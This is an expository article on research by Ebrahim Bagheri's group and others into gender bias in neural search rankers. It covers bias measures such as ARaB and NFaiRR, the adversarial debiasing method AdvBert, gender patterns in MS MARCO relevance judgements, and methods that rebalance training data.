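# Ebrahim Bagheri's research on gender bias in information retrieval

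## Search rankers, gender bias and the group's starting point

Gender bias in information retrieval is a lean towards one gender in the documents a search system returns, where the query gives no reason for it. In an example from Toronto Metropolitan University's *Can AI be fair?* (2026), a search for "nurse" might bring up mostly images of women and a search for "police officer" mostly images of men. Ebrahim Bagheri, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has worked on the problem since 2021 with Amin Bigdeli, Negar Arabzadeh, Shirin Seyedsalehi, Morteza Zihayat and others. They study text rather than images. They look for the source of the bias in the data search systems learn from, and try to reduce it without making the results less relevant.

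### How a search system ranks documents

The task is ad hoc retrieval, in which a user types a free-form query and the system ranks the documents in a fixed collection by relevance. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024), the manuscript of the group's monograph, describes the usual two stages. First, BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, fetches a few hundred or a thousand candidates from a collection of millions. Then a neural ranker, usually a fine-tuned language model such as BERT, rescores and reorders the candidates. The second stage takes far more computation per document, but it can match a query about physicians to a passage about doctors.

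In a common design called the cross-encoder, the language model takes the query and document as a single text and turns them into one vector, which a small network then converts into a relevance score. A ranker that works this way can only reorder the documents BM25 has fetched, so if all of them are about men, the final list will be too.

The ranker learns its scores from triples. Each triple holds a query, a document that carries a relevance judgement (a label saying that it is relevant to the query) and a negative sample, which stands in as an irrelevant document. Training usually minimises a margin loss. For one triple it is

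L = max(0, m − Φ(q, d⁺) + Φ(q, d⁻))

Here Φ(q, d) is the ranker's score for document d and query q, d⁺ is the relevant document, d⁻ is the negative sample, and m is a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 1. If the relevant document scores 3 and the negative sample scores 1, the loss is zero and the network doesn't change. If they score 1.5 and 1, the loss is 0.5, and training adjusts the network to raise the first score and lower the second. The full loss is the average over all triples.

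This formula has no term for gender, but any feature that separates relevant documents from negative samples helps lower the loss. If the relevant documents mention men more often, the ranker can use male words as a signal of relevance. Researchers can intervene in the choice of documents, the loss, or the representation behind Φ, and Bagheri's group has tried all three.

Nearly all of this research uses MS MARCO, a public collection of 8,841,822 passages. Its queries are real questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, and human annotators marked the relevant passages. The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR@10. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or zero if the top ten contain none, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores. For example, three queries whose first relevant passages are at rank 1, rank 4 and outside the top ten score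 1, 0.25 and 0, which average about 0.42.

*Gender disentangled representation learning in neural rankers* (Seyedsalehi, Salamat and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural rankers have raised the mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10) on MS MARCO from about 0.19 to more than 0.45. That makes returning to BM25 an unattractive way to address bias. However, MRR@10 depends only on the position of the first relevant passage, so a method can replace everything below that passage with more neutral text without lowering the score.

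### The finding the group started from

Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, compared BM25 with six neural rankers, two of them based on BERT. They needed queries whose results should not favour either gender. For each of the seven rankers, they took the 500 MS MARCO test queries whose top ten results leaned most towards men and the 500 that leaned most towards women. Together, these lists contained 3,924 different queries. Three crowd workers sorted each query by whether it referred to a gender, and a majority agreed on 3,750 of them: 1,765 non-gendered (such as "what is the meaning of resurrect"), 1,202 male, 742 female, and 41 with other or multiple genders.

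Every query selected for the set produced strongly gender-biased results from at least one ranker, so the figures can be used to compare rankers but not to estimate bias in an average search.

To measure the lean, Rekabsaz and Schedl took 32 male words, such as *he* and *man*, and 32 female words, such as *she* and *woman*. They subtracted the presence of female words in the results from that of male words, so positive values mean a male lean. One version of the measure is the share of top-ten passages with any male word minus the share with any female word. Another, ARaB, uses word counts here and gives more weight to higher-ranked passages.

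| Ranker | MRR | Male minus female share of top ten (percentage points) | ARaB, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.192 | 3.9 | 0.076 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.240 | 4.7 | 0.089 |
| PACRR | 0.242 | 4.3 | 0.104 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.268 | 4.5 | 0.066 |
| BERT-Base | 0.342 | 5.6 | 0.102 |
| BERT-Large | 0.353 | 5.2 | 0.100 |

All the rankers showed a male bias, including KNRM, the sixth neural ranker. Rekabsaz and Schedl found that the neural rankers were more biased than BM25 in all but four of 96 comparisons across measures and list lengths. Most of the exceptions came from ConvKNRM, whose ARaB in the table is below that of BM25. They also trained the four neural rankers that don't use BERT twice, once from random word vectors and once from pre-trained ones. The pre-trained vectors raised the bias or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons.

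The male lean of every ranker may partly reflect a collection that mentions men more often, and Rekabsaz and Schedl state that their measures do not correct for this. The evidence for the neural rankers' extra lean is stronger, because all seven rankers searched the same passages. That extra lean is small, less than two percentage points for BERT-Base on the easy-to-read measure. Bias also did not simply rise with quality, since BERT-Large found relevant passages slightly better than BERT-Base and leaned slightly less. It therefore remained possible that bias could be reduced without losing relevance.

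### AdvBert

*Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021) proposed AdvBert, a remedy for gender bias that Bagheri's group set out to improve on. AdvBert starts from an ordinary BERT ranker, in which a small network predicts relevance from the vector for a query and passage. It adds a second network, the adversary, which uses the same vector to predict whether the query and passage together contain gendered wording.

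The adversary is trained normally to improve its prediction, but a gradient reversal layer sits between it and BERT. Training a network means passing correction signals (gradients) backwards through it, and this layer multiplies the adversary's signals by −λ before they reach BERT. Corrections that would have made gender easier to read from the vector therefore make it harder, and a larger λ strengthens this effect. The relevance network's signals are not reversed, so BERT keeps the information needed for ranking while ideally losing the information that reveals gender.

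The adversary's label records only whether the text is gendered, not which gender it favours, so AdvBert steers away from gendered text in general rather than from male text. About 79% of the training examples were non-gendered, and the adversary predicted poorly on such unbalanced data, which made its reversed signals useless. Rekabsaz and colleagues therefore had to balance the two classes. Results also varied during training, so they saved 20 versions of the model from each run and chose among them afterwards.

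From the 1,765 queries, two researchers picked 215 for which a gender lean would be socially problematic, such as "how important is a governor?". The NFaiRR score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the results are more neutral. A four-layer BERT ranker scored 0.854 and its AdvBert counterpart 0.931, but mean reciprocal rank fell by about a quarter, from 0.216 to 0.160. When Rekabsaz and colleagues instead chose a version that balanced neutrality and relevance, NFaiRR was 0.900 and mean reciprocal rank was 0.215. AdvBert could therefore achieve more than half of the neutrality gain with almost no loss in mean reciprocal rank.

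The same experiment complicates the 2020 finding. On these 215 queries, BM25 was less neutral than every neural ranker, scoring 0.786 against BERT's 0.854. Rekabsaz and colleagues attribute this to BM25's noisier results. The measures also differ. ARaB lets male and female words cancel out across a list, while NFaiRR marks down each unbalanced passage whichever way it leans. In the monograph, Seyedsalehi and colleagues report both results and still conclude that neural methods tend to increase gender bias compared with BM25, which is true of the net male lean on the 1,765 queries but not of neutrality on the 215.

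### The group and its work since 2021

Most of the work comes from Toronto Metropolitan University, called Ryerson University until 2022. Bagheri directed its Laboratory for Systems, Software and Semantics and held a Canada Research Chair in Social Information Retrieval, according to the presenters' biographies in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems*, a 2023 conference tutorial by Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues. The later monograph has the same title. Papers from 2025 list Bagheri at the University of Toronto. Zihayat, a professor at Toronto Metropolitan, works on user modelling and fairness. Bigdeli was a research associate there and later moved to the University of Waterloo, where Arabzadeh did her doctorate on ad hoc and conversational search. Seyedsalehi wrote her doctoral thesis under Bagheri and Zihayat.

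The group's first two papers on the subject appeared in 2021. One reported gender stereotypes in the relevance judgements of MS MARCO, and the other rewrote queries so that BM25 returned less biased results. In 2022 the group turned to neural rankers. *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases* (SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2022) added a penalty for gendered documents to the loss function. Bhaskar Mitra of Microsoft Research was a co-author. Another paper that year changed how negative samples were chosen, without changing the loss function. *De-biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2023), which Mitra also co-authored, introduced a method that balances the training data.

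Three longer works date from 2025. The disentanglement paper by Seyedsalehi and colleagues splits the ranker's vector into a gender part and a content part and ranks by content alone, an approach they describe as close to AdvBert. Seyedsalehi's thesis, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems*, adds a training schedule that begins with neutral documents and gradually brings in biased ones. The monograph by Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, published on 10 February 2025, runs to 174 pages in the journal *Foundations and Trends in Information Retrieval*. Its authors include Batool AlMousawi and Zack Marshall of the University of Calgary. *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*, by Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri, extends the group's loss penalty to a wider set of penalties and rewards.

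### Two definitions of fairness

The group uses one definition of fairness for gender-neutral queries and another for gendered ones. Seyedsalehi and colleagues state both in the disentanglement paper.

A gender-neutral query, such as "how to become an engineer", is one whose answer does not depend on gender. For such queries, a ranker is fair if its results lean toward neither gender, or Ψ(R) → 0, where R is the ranked list and Ψ measures its gender bias.

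A gendered query concerns a man, a woman, or a matter tied to one sex, such as signs of pregnancy or the usual age for prostate cancer. The user wants results that lean toward one gender, so balance would be the wrong test of fairness. The ranker is fair if it is about equally effective for male and female queries, that is, if E(Q_m) ≈ E(Q_f), where E is a measure of effectiveness such as MRR@10, and Q_m and Q_f are the sets of male and female queries.

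The second definition responds to a finding by Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022) in *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers*. Male queries in the training data are more closely associated with their relevant documents than female queries are, so rankers learn to answer male queries more easily. This definition is also harder to interpret than the first, because the two sets contain different questions and one set may be more difficult. A gap in scores therefore doesn't prove that the ranker treats anyone unfairly.

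A ranker can also meet one definition and fail the other. Stripping gender from the ranker's vectors may make its results for the engineering query neutral, but it also removes information required for the query about pregnancy. A convincing test of such a method must cover both kinds of query.

In the monograph, Seyedsalehi and colleagues connect these ideas to two standard notions of fairness. Group fairness means treating groups comparably, and they apply it to neutral queries, for which two documents that are identical except for gender should be equally likely to be retrieved. Individual fairness means treating similar individuals similarly, and they classify the gap between male and female queries as a matter of individual fairness. The second label fits poorly because comparing average scores for two sets of queries compares groups.

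### Fairness of exposure

Much of the research on fair ranking deals with a different problem, the fair treatment of people who are ranked or whose offerings are ranked, such as job candidates, sellers and landlords. Users look mostly at the top of a list, so a higher position brings more attention, which can lead to a job or a sale. Fairness of exposure means that each person or group gets a fair share of that attention. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) examines a common version, in which exposure should be proportional to relevance.

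For example, a recruiter might search for engineers and get four equally qualified candidates, with two men ranked above two women. If attention falls with rank as 1/log₂(1 + rank), a common assumption, the four positions get attention weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. The men average 0.82 and the women 0.47, so the men get about 1.75 times the exposure despite equal relevance, which is unfair by this standard.

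When a student searches for advice on becoming an engineer, the results are passages, and no candidate gains or loses a place. Bagheri's group studies the content of those passages, for instance whether they refer to an engineer as "he". Any harm would be to the reader's idea of who becomes an engineer. A passage written by a woman can be full of male pronouns, so a list could give women authors their full share of exposure while its text still refers mostly to men.

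Each approach relies on a proxy that can be disputed. Exposure research usually uses relevance to judge who deserves attention, but Balagopalan and colleagues object that relevance scores exist to serve the searcher and do not measure merit. Bagheri's group avoids the question of merit for neutral queries, but has to decide which queries are neutral and which words make a text male or female.

The group does not always distinguish between the two problems. The monograph discusses exposure for documents about male and female scientists. Seyedsalehi motivates her thesis with a company whose system shortlists men for a data science job, but her experiments rank MS MARCO passages. Testing whether the same methods would give women a fairer place on that shortlist would require data on candidates.

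## Measuring gender bias in documents and ranked lists

Bagheri's group uses three measures of gender bias in search results. Two of them, ARaB and NFaiRR, come from Navid Rekabsaz and colleagues. The group built the third on LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), software that counts the words in a text by category. All three start from counts of male and female words in each document.

### ARaB

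ARaB, or Average Ranking Bias, starts with a male score and a female score for each document. Rekabsaz and Schedl give two versions. In the word-count version, the female score of document d is

mag_f(d) = Σ log #(w, d)

where the sum runs over a list of female words and #(w, d) is the number of times word w appears in d. The logarithm limits the effect of a passage that repeats "she" twenty times. Read literally, the formula gives no credit for a word that appears once, because log 1 is 0, so it needs a small change in practice, such as log(1 + count). In the presence version, the female score is 1 if the document contains any word on the list and 0 if it contains none. The male score works the same way.

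The next step is a running average. At each rank x, ARaB takes the average male-minus-female score of documents 1 to x. It then averages these values down to a cutoff t, usually ten:

ARaB_t(q) = (1/t) Σₓ (1/x) Σᵢ [mag_m(dᵢ) − mag_f(dᵢ)], with x from 1 to t and i from 1 to x

Suppose the first three documents score 2, 0 and −1. The running averages are 2, 1 and 0.33, so ARaB is 1.11. Reversing the order changes the running averages to −1, −0.5 and 0.33 and ARaB to −0.39, so the list leans female instead of male. In a list of ten, the first document counts about 29 times as much as the tenth.

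A ranker's ARaB score is an average over all queries, so leans towards male words on some queries can cancel leans towards female words on others. For example, a ranker might return passages whose only gendered words are male for "how important is a governor?" and passages whose only gendered words are female for "when do babies start eating whole foods", two of the 215 socially sensitive queries. In the presence version of ARaB, these queries score 1 and −1, which average to 0. The ranker would appear unbiased even though its results follow stereotypes about politics and child care. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that their average leaves out how bias is distributed across queries. A value near zero is therefore weak evidence of fairness, although a clearly positive ARaB is good evidence of a net lean towards male words.

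### NFaiRR

NFaiRR avoids this problem by scoring each document for neutrality first. Let m and f be the numbers of male and female words in document d. If m + f is no more than a threshold τ, the document gets a neutrality score of 1. Otherwise its score is

ω(d) = 1 − |m/(m + f) − ½| − |f/(m + f) − ½|

A document with six male words and four female ones scores 0.8, and a document with words of only one gender scores 0. Rekabsaz and colleagues set the threshold τ to 1, so a passage with a single "he" counts as fully neutral and a passage with two counts as fully biased. Their list has 158 words per gender, including first names given to one sex at least 75% of the time in American birth records.

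The neutrality scores are then added up, with less weight for lower ranks:

FaiRR(q) = Σᵢ ω(dᵢ) / log₂(1 + i)

NFaiRR divides this sum by the highest sum possible from any ordering of a background set. In the original experiments, the background set was BM25's top 200 passages. For example, three results with neutrality scores of 0, 1 and 0.8 give a discounted sum of 1.03. If the 200 passages include at least three fully neutral ones, the highest possible sum is 2.13, and NFaiRR is 0.48. The discount is gentler than ARaB's, since the first of ten documents counts only about 3.5 times as much as the tenth.

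NFaiRR is 0 for both the governor query and the babies query, so the average is also 0, the worst possible score. But a low score could come from text about men or text about women, so NFaiRR can't show that a ranker favours men.

The same framework also helps separate the ranker's contribution to bias from the collection's, which ARaB does not do. As a baseline, Rekabsaz and colleagues calculated the expected score of a set of passages in random order. Every ranker scored below this baseline on the 215 queries, so the collection does not fully explain the gendered text near the top of the rankings.

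### The group's LIWC measure

LIWC has categories for male and female references. The group subtracts one from the other, as Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe in the monograph. In symbols,

B(d) = M(d) − F(d)

where M(d) and F(d) are the shares of words in d that refer to males and females. The bias of a list is the average of B(d) over its documents, and positive values mean a male lean.

The LIWC score differs from ARaB mainly in its dictionary, which psychologists developed for general text analysis. It is calculated much like ARaB but without the extra weight for high ranks, and male and female leanings cancel each other out in both. If a method lowers both scores, the two results therefore don't independently confirm that it reduces bias. The group also goes beyond counting pronouns by using LIWC's psychological categories, such as emotion and cognition, to compare the documents returned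 for male and female queries.

### What word counts miss

A count of gendered words records which genders a passage mentions but not how it portrays them. Consider three invented sentences:

- "She proved that a woman can run an engineering firm" rebuts a stereotype. It has two female words and no male ones, so its neutrality score is 0.
- "The fairer sex has no head for engineering" is a stereotype, but it has no pronoun or other obvious gendered word, so it would probably count as neutral.
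- "A man should lead and a woman should follow" has one word of each kind. ARaB gives it 0 and NFaiRR gives it a perfect 1.

Rekabsaz and colleagues defend short word lists as favoring precision over coverage. The lists miss many references to gender, but the words on them are rarely ambiguous. This addresses the concern about noise, but not the problem with the first and third sentences, where the software counts the right words and the score is still misleading.

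In their 2023 paper on relevance judgements, Bigdeli and colleagues call ARaB and the LIWC scores "proxy measures" and say that nobody has shown them, in theory or by experiment, to be the best measures or even reliable ones. In Chapter 8 of the monograph, Seyedsalehi and colleagues write that the field lacks both validation of its measures and research on how to validate them, so it is uncertain what the measures capture. Asking people to label documents as biased could introduce the labellers' own biases. The monograph suggests showing people two lists for the same query and asking which is more biased, because people can compare lists more consistently than they can rate them.

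Rekabsaz and Schedl have since co-authored *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison* (Ratz et al., 2024), which describes reliable measures as hard to define because gender tendencies in documents are hard to capture, and proposes a new framework. A fall in ARaB shows that gendered words near the top of the results have become rarer or better balanced, but not necessarily that the results have become less stereotyped.

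### How far the measures agree

In *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures* (Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022), the group compared the measures using BM25's top ten results for the 1,765 gender-neutral queries. They ranked the queries by bias under each measure and divided each ranking into quarters. The measures agreed best on the most and least biased queries. In the two middle quarters, ARaB and NFaiRR agreed on only about half the queries, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

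They then recalculated the scores with random samples of 75%, 50% and 25% of a list of 400 gendered words. The scores changed noticeably, and with fewer words the queries became harder to tell apart. The monograph overstates this result by describing it as sensitivity to slight changes in the list, since even the smallest cut removed a quarter of the words. The result still matters for comparing papers, because Rekabsaz and Schedl's 2020 list was about a fifth as long as the one in the NFaiRR paper.

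Klasnja and colleagues' third finding, that the measures themselves lean male, is less convincing. They base it on male references having the strongest correlation of all the LIWC categories with both versions of ARaB and with NFaiRR. But the formulas treat male and female words identically. If male words are more common in the passages, they will account for more of the variation in any score of this kind.

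Whether a method looks better or worse than another can depend on the measure used. When Bigdeli and colleagues tested AdvBert, the adversarially trained ranker, on the 215 queries, it did worse than an ordinary ranker on ARaB but better on the LIWC measure.

According to the monograph, the measures take little computation, but they depend on English pronouns and nouns, so they may not transfer to languages with genderless pronouns. It is also unclear how well they would adapt to attributes such as age or ethnicity.

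### An outside criticism and a fourth measure

In *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) object to both measures that the group borrowed. They argue that ARaB has no upper limit, so its values are not properly comparable between queries. This is true of the word-count version, but the presence version always lies between −1 and 1. They also object that NFaiRR gives the same score of zero to a list of passages about men and a list split between passages about men and passages about women.

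Their alternative, TExFAIR, measures how much attention each gender's words receive across the whole list. It divides the count of each gendered word by the length of the passage and discounts the result by rank. Adding these values up gives the male and female shares of attention, p_m and p_f. The score is

TExFAIR = 1 − R × (|p_m − ½| + |p_f − ½|)

where R is the rank-weighted proportion of results that contain any gendered word. If most results have none, R is small and the score stays high.

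The table shows the formulas applied to three invented lists. Each list has two 50-word passages, each with two gendered words. The ARaB values are calculated with the presence version, and the NFaiRR values on the assumption that the background set has enough neutral passages for a perfect score.

| List | ARaB | LIWC | NFaiRR | TExFAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two male passages | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
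| A male passage, then a female one | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Two passages, each with one male and one female word | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mixed list is perfectly balanced according to LIWC, as bad as possible according to NFaiRR, and fairly good according to TExFAIR. NFaiRR is more suitable if readers open one passage and leave, and TExFAIR is more suitable if they scan the list.

Abolghasemi and colleagues compared BM25 with ten neural rankers on the same two sets of neutral queries that Bagheri's group uses. The correlation between NFaiRR and TExFAIR across queries was only 0.34 to 0.55, but almost all the neural rankers were significantly fairer than BM25 on both measures and both query sets. On the larger set, BERT scored 0.779 on NFaiRR and 0.758 on TExFAIR, while BM25 scored 0.723 and 0.748.

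Rekabsaz and Schedl also used the larger set when they found that neural rankers lean further towards men. Measures of net male lean and neutrality can therefore give opposite results even on the same queries.

### Two genders

Every score above uses only male and female words, although Seyedsalehi and colleagues criticise this practice in chapter 2 of the monograph. They argue that neither sex nor gender is binary, and that systems trained on data with only two categories serve transgender and non-binary people worse. They cite a review of 58 papers on software that recognises gender from faces, in which about 95% of the papers treated gender as binary.

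Bigdeli and colleagues say they used two genders in their experiments because the available datasets consist mostly of queries about men or women. Rekabsaz and Schedl's data support this, since their crowd workers classified only about 1% of queries as involving other or multiple genders.

Because "they" is on neither list, a passage about a non-binary person can count as perfectly neutral, just like a passage that mentions nobody. A ranker that never returned passages about non-binary people would score no worse on any of these measures.

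Rekabsaz and colleagues present NFaiRR as general enough for more than two groups, but extending it would take more than additional data. With three groups and an expected share of one third each, a passage about only one group would score −1/3, so the formula would need rescaling to stay between 0 and 1. The monograph also describes GenderCARE, a set of measures for language models that covers non-binary identities, and suggests ways to apply it to search.

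### Documents that differ only in gendered words

Another approach keeps the content of a document fixed and changes only its gendered words. Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2023) built the *Grep-BiasIR* dataset for this purpose. It has 118 gender-neutral queries on seven topics, including careers, child care and appearance. Each query has one relevant and one irrelevant document, each in male, female and neutral versions, for a total of 708 texts. For the query "how to become ceo", the versions of the relevant document discuss what enables some men, some women or some people to become CEOs. If a ranker scores the versions differently, the wording must be the cause. The dataset is small, and Krieg and colleagues note that its creator and both reviewers had Western backgrounds.

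*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) used this dataset to test five dense retrievers. A dense retriever turns the query and the document into separate vectors and scores their similarity, whereas a cross-encoder reads the query and document together. Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where scores differed, neutral versions tended to score above gendered ones, and male versions above female ones.

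The retrievers favoured neutral wording over male wording, and male wording over female wording. Part of the preference for neutral wording was legitimate. In the cases with the largest gaps, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in a query about a partner's height, and a retriever should score such a match higher.

Chen and colleagues looked for where the differences arise inside the model by running it on two versions of a document, copying internal values from one run into the other, and measuring how far the score moved. The gender signal was already present in the vectors for the input words. A small number of attention heads, the components that pass information between words, carried it into the final score. These heads also carried information about matching words, so removing gender there could make the relevance scores less accurate. This helps explain why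 gender and relevance are hard to separate.

Abolghasemi and colleagues applied the same idea to the whole MS MARCO collection. They swapped gendered words and names, reran the rankers and scored how similar the old and new lists were, with 1 meaning identical. BM25 and three BERT-type rankers all scored between 0.95 and 0.98. BM25's lists changed least, even though its results were the least neutral. A ranker can therefore be almost insensitive to gender and still return heavily gendered results, because the passages that match the query are gendered.

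Tests of this kind isolate the ranker's contribution to gender bias, which word counts cannot do. But the tests do not measure what users see, and a small difference in score may not change a document's rank.

### Effects on readers

In the papers that test and apply these measures, Bagheri's group scores text and does not study readers. Evidence that gendered results can change beliefs comes from image search. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson found that changing the proportions of men and women in image results for a job shifted people's estimates of how many men and women do that job.

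The experiment supports the group's concern, but it used pictures, and gender is easier to notice in a picture than in a pronoun in the middle of a passage. A comparable test for text would give people ranked passages with different ARaB or NFaiRR scores and then ask about their beliefs. It would also show how much either score has to change before it affects a reader.

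## Gender bias in training data and ways to rebalance it

Neural rankers learn from human relevance judgements, so they can also pick up any difference in how the judged passages treat men and women. Bagheri's group has looked for such differences in the MS MARCO judgements and tried several ways to change the training data without modifying the ranker's design or loss function.

### Gender in the relevance judgements

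In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021) compared the passages judged relevant to male, female and neutral queries in MS MARCO. The dataset does not label its queries by gender, so they trained eight classifiers on Rekabsaz and Schedl's queries, which crowd workers had labelled with the same three categories.

A fine-tuned BERT model did best, with an accuracy of 85.6%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, was 0.872 for male queries, 0.862 for neutral ones and 0.816 for female ones. Models that give each word one fixed vector, regardless of context, did worse. The weakest, fastText, had an accuracy of 75.0% and an F1 score of 0.615 on female queries.

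Bigdeli and colleagues then ran the BERT classifier on 51,827 MS MARCO development queries. It labelled 48,200 as neutral, 2,222 as male and 1,405 as female. They kept all the female queries and drew 1,405 at random from each of the other groups.

The accuracy figure is a poor guide to how many queries in these groups are mislabeled, because neutral queries made up about half of the classifier's training data but 93% of the queries it later labeled. If it wrongly marked just 2% of the neutral queries as gendered, roughly 1,000 of the 3,627 gendered labels would be wrong. A check with LIWC, the word-counting software, is reassuring. It counted mainly female references in the passages for female queries, mainly male references in those for male queries, and no clear lean in those for neutral queries.

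LIWC also found differences in psychological vocabulary:

- **Emotion:** Positive emotion was about equal. Passages for female queries had more negative emotion overall, with more anxiety and sadness, while those for male queries had more anger.
- **Cognition:** Passages for female queries had more words about thinking, such as words of insight, causation and certainty.
- **Drives:** Passages for male queries had more words about affiliation, achievement and power. Those for female queries had more about reward and avoiding risk.
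- **Personal concerns:** Passages for male queries scored higher overall, including on work and leisure.

Bigdeli and colleagues compared these patterns with psychological research on men and women. Where psychologists had found no real difference between the sexes, as with the experience of anger, the researchers treated the difference in the passages as a stereotype. They concluded that stereotypes are prevalent in the judgements.

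That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study presents the differences as bar charts without significance tests, and the male and female queries cover different topics. In the crowd-labelled data, the female queries include "what is mammogram screening?" and the male ones include a question about the skateboarder Tony Hawk's net worth. A good passage about cancer screening will probably contain more words expressing anxiety than one about an athlete's net worth, even if nobody holds a stereotype. Separating stereotype from subject matter would require male and female queries on the same topics.

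In the monograph, Seyedsalehi and colleagues consider two ways bias could enter the relevance judgements. Annotators might favour passages that fit a stereotype, or the passages they had to choose from might already be gendered. Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) tested the first possibility in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the relevance of male and female versions of documents from the Grep-BiasIR dataset. According to Seyedsalehi and colleagues, relevant documents that fitted a stereotype, such as female versions of texts on domestic work, tended to get higher ratings, but the differences were small and mostly not significant. A further experiment with ten men and ten women found no significant effect of the rater's own gender, though so small a sample could easily miss one. These results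 give little reason to blame the annotators, so the passages themselves are the more likely source of bias.

In a later analysis of 10,000 male and female MS MARCO queries, Seyedsalehi found that about 16% of the male queries returned mainly female documents, while more than 22% of the female queries returned mainly male ones. A collection that mentions men more often would also produce this difference.

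### Lower effectiveness on female queries

The 2021 study examined the content of relevant passages. A year later, Seyedsalehi and colleagues asked whether rankers find those passages equally well for male and female queries. They used the same classifier to select 1,405 test queries of each kind, then measured MRR@10 for BM25 and for versions of Sentence-BERT, a neural retriever, built on different language models.

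| Ranker | Male queries | Female queries | Difference | Difference as share of female score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 0.4065 | 0.3397 | 0.067 | 19.7% |
| MiniLM | 0.4913 | 0.4292 | 0.062 | 14.5% |
| BM25 | 0.2783 | 0.2284 | 0.050 | 21.8% |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper names a paired t-test as a suitable check, but this test does not fit because the male and female queries are different questions and do not form pairs. Seyedsalehi found the gap again in the 2025 thesis, with scores of 0.3939 for male queries and 0.3178 for female ones, and also reported the spread of the scores. Based on those figures, the difference is nearly six standard errors, so it would also be significant in an unpaired test.

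Seyedsalehi and colleagues attribute the gap to word overlap. They used BM25 to score each training query against its relevant passage and found that male queries tended to score higher than female ones. Male queries should therefore be easier for a ranker to learn from, because their relevant passages tend to repeat more of the query's words. With less overlap, the ranker has to learn that different words can mean the same thing.

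BM25 has the largest relative gap in the table, even though it is a fixed formula that is not trained on the relevance judgements. Neural training therefore did not create the disparity. Training may still have affected its size, but whether it seems to have narrowed or widened the gap depends on the measure used. The neural rankers' gaps are smaller than BM25's as a share of the female score but larger in absolute terms.

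A simpler explanation is that the female test queries are harder for any ranker, because they too share fewer words with their answers. The paper's sample queries suggest a possible reason. All five male examples ask about a named man, such as "how tall is jon jones?", and a passage that answers such a question will nearly always repeat the name. Two of the five female examples are about health, and a passage on the effects of being pregnant can use many words other than those in the query. Ten examples are too few to show whether this holds across thousands of queries, but comparing male and female queries about named people would be an easy test.

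### Balancing word overlap

If unequal overlap in the training data causes the gap, equalising the overlap should narrow it. Seyedsalehi and colleagues tried this in two ways, starting from 14,000 male and 14,000 female training queries. Both methods sort the queries into bins by their BM25 score with the relevant passage.

Query matching draws a male query at random, pairs it with a female query from the same bin, and repeats until no more pairs are available. It then drops the unpaired queries. If a low-overlap bin holds 100 male and 150 female queries, for example, matching keeps 100 of each and discards the other 50 female queries along with their human judgements.

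Query generation instead supplies the missing queries. For each MS MARCO passage, the language model DocT5 writes five queries that the passage could answer. The classifier labels these queries by gender, and BM25 scores each one against the passage it came from. The method then adds generated queries to each bin until the male and female counts are equal. In the example, the low-overlap bin would gain 50 male queries.

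Both methods significantly reduced the gap. The result was clearest for a ranker built on DistilRoBERTa, which scored similarly on male and female queries while its average over all queries held steady. Generation narrowed the gap more than matching did, and overall effectiveness was comparable to or better than the original ranker's. The paper shows the sizes of these changes only in a chart.

These results suggest that training data contribute to the disparity, but they don't establish that overlap is the reason. Generation also gives the ranker more, and more varied, training examples, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues credit its better results to this. A fair control would add the same number of generated queries without balancing them. Matching is puzzling for a different reason. It mostly discards female queries from the low-overlap bins, because they are more common there, so the ranker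 trains on fewer of the female queries it ranks poorly.

### Adding matched pairs

The 2023 method of Bigdeli and colleagues also uses generated queries, but it balances the psychological vocabulary that the 2021 study had measured. It has four steps:

1. A T5 language model, trained on existing pairs of queries and relevant passages, writes a query for each passage in the collection.
2. The 2021 classifier labels the queries by gender. This produced 298,389 female, 460,776 male and about 8.06 million neutral queries. Each passage takes the gender of its query.
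3. LIWC turns each passage into a list of 22 numbers, which record its vocabulary of emotion, cognition, drives and personal concerns. For each query of one gender, the method finds the query of the other gender whose passage has the most similar list.
4. The matched pairs join the original training data, and a ranker trains on the combined set in the usual way.

For example, a query about an actress's illness might be matched with one about a footballer's injury if their passages have similar proportions of sad, anxious and work-related words. These words are balanced across genders in the added data, so the ranker is less likely to learn to associate them with one gender.

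Bigdeli and colleagues trained BERT-base with increasing amounts of added data and tested it on the 6,980 standard MS MARCO development queries. MRR@10 was 0.3080 with no added pairs, 0.3100 at a ratio of 5%, 0.3039 at 15%, 0.3002 at 25% and 0.2905 at 35%. Only the drop at 35% was statistically significant, so they used 25% for the remaining experiments.

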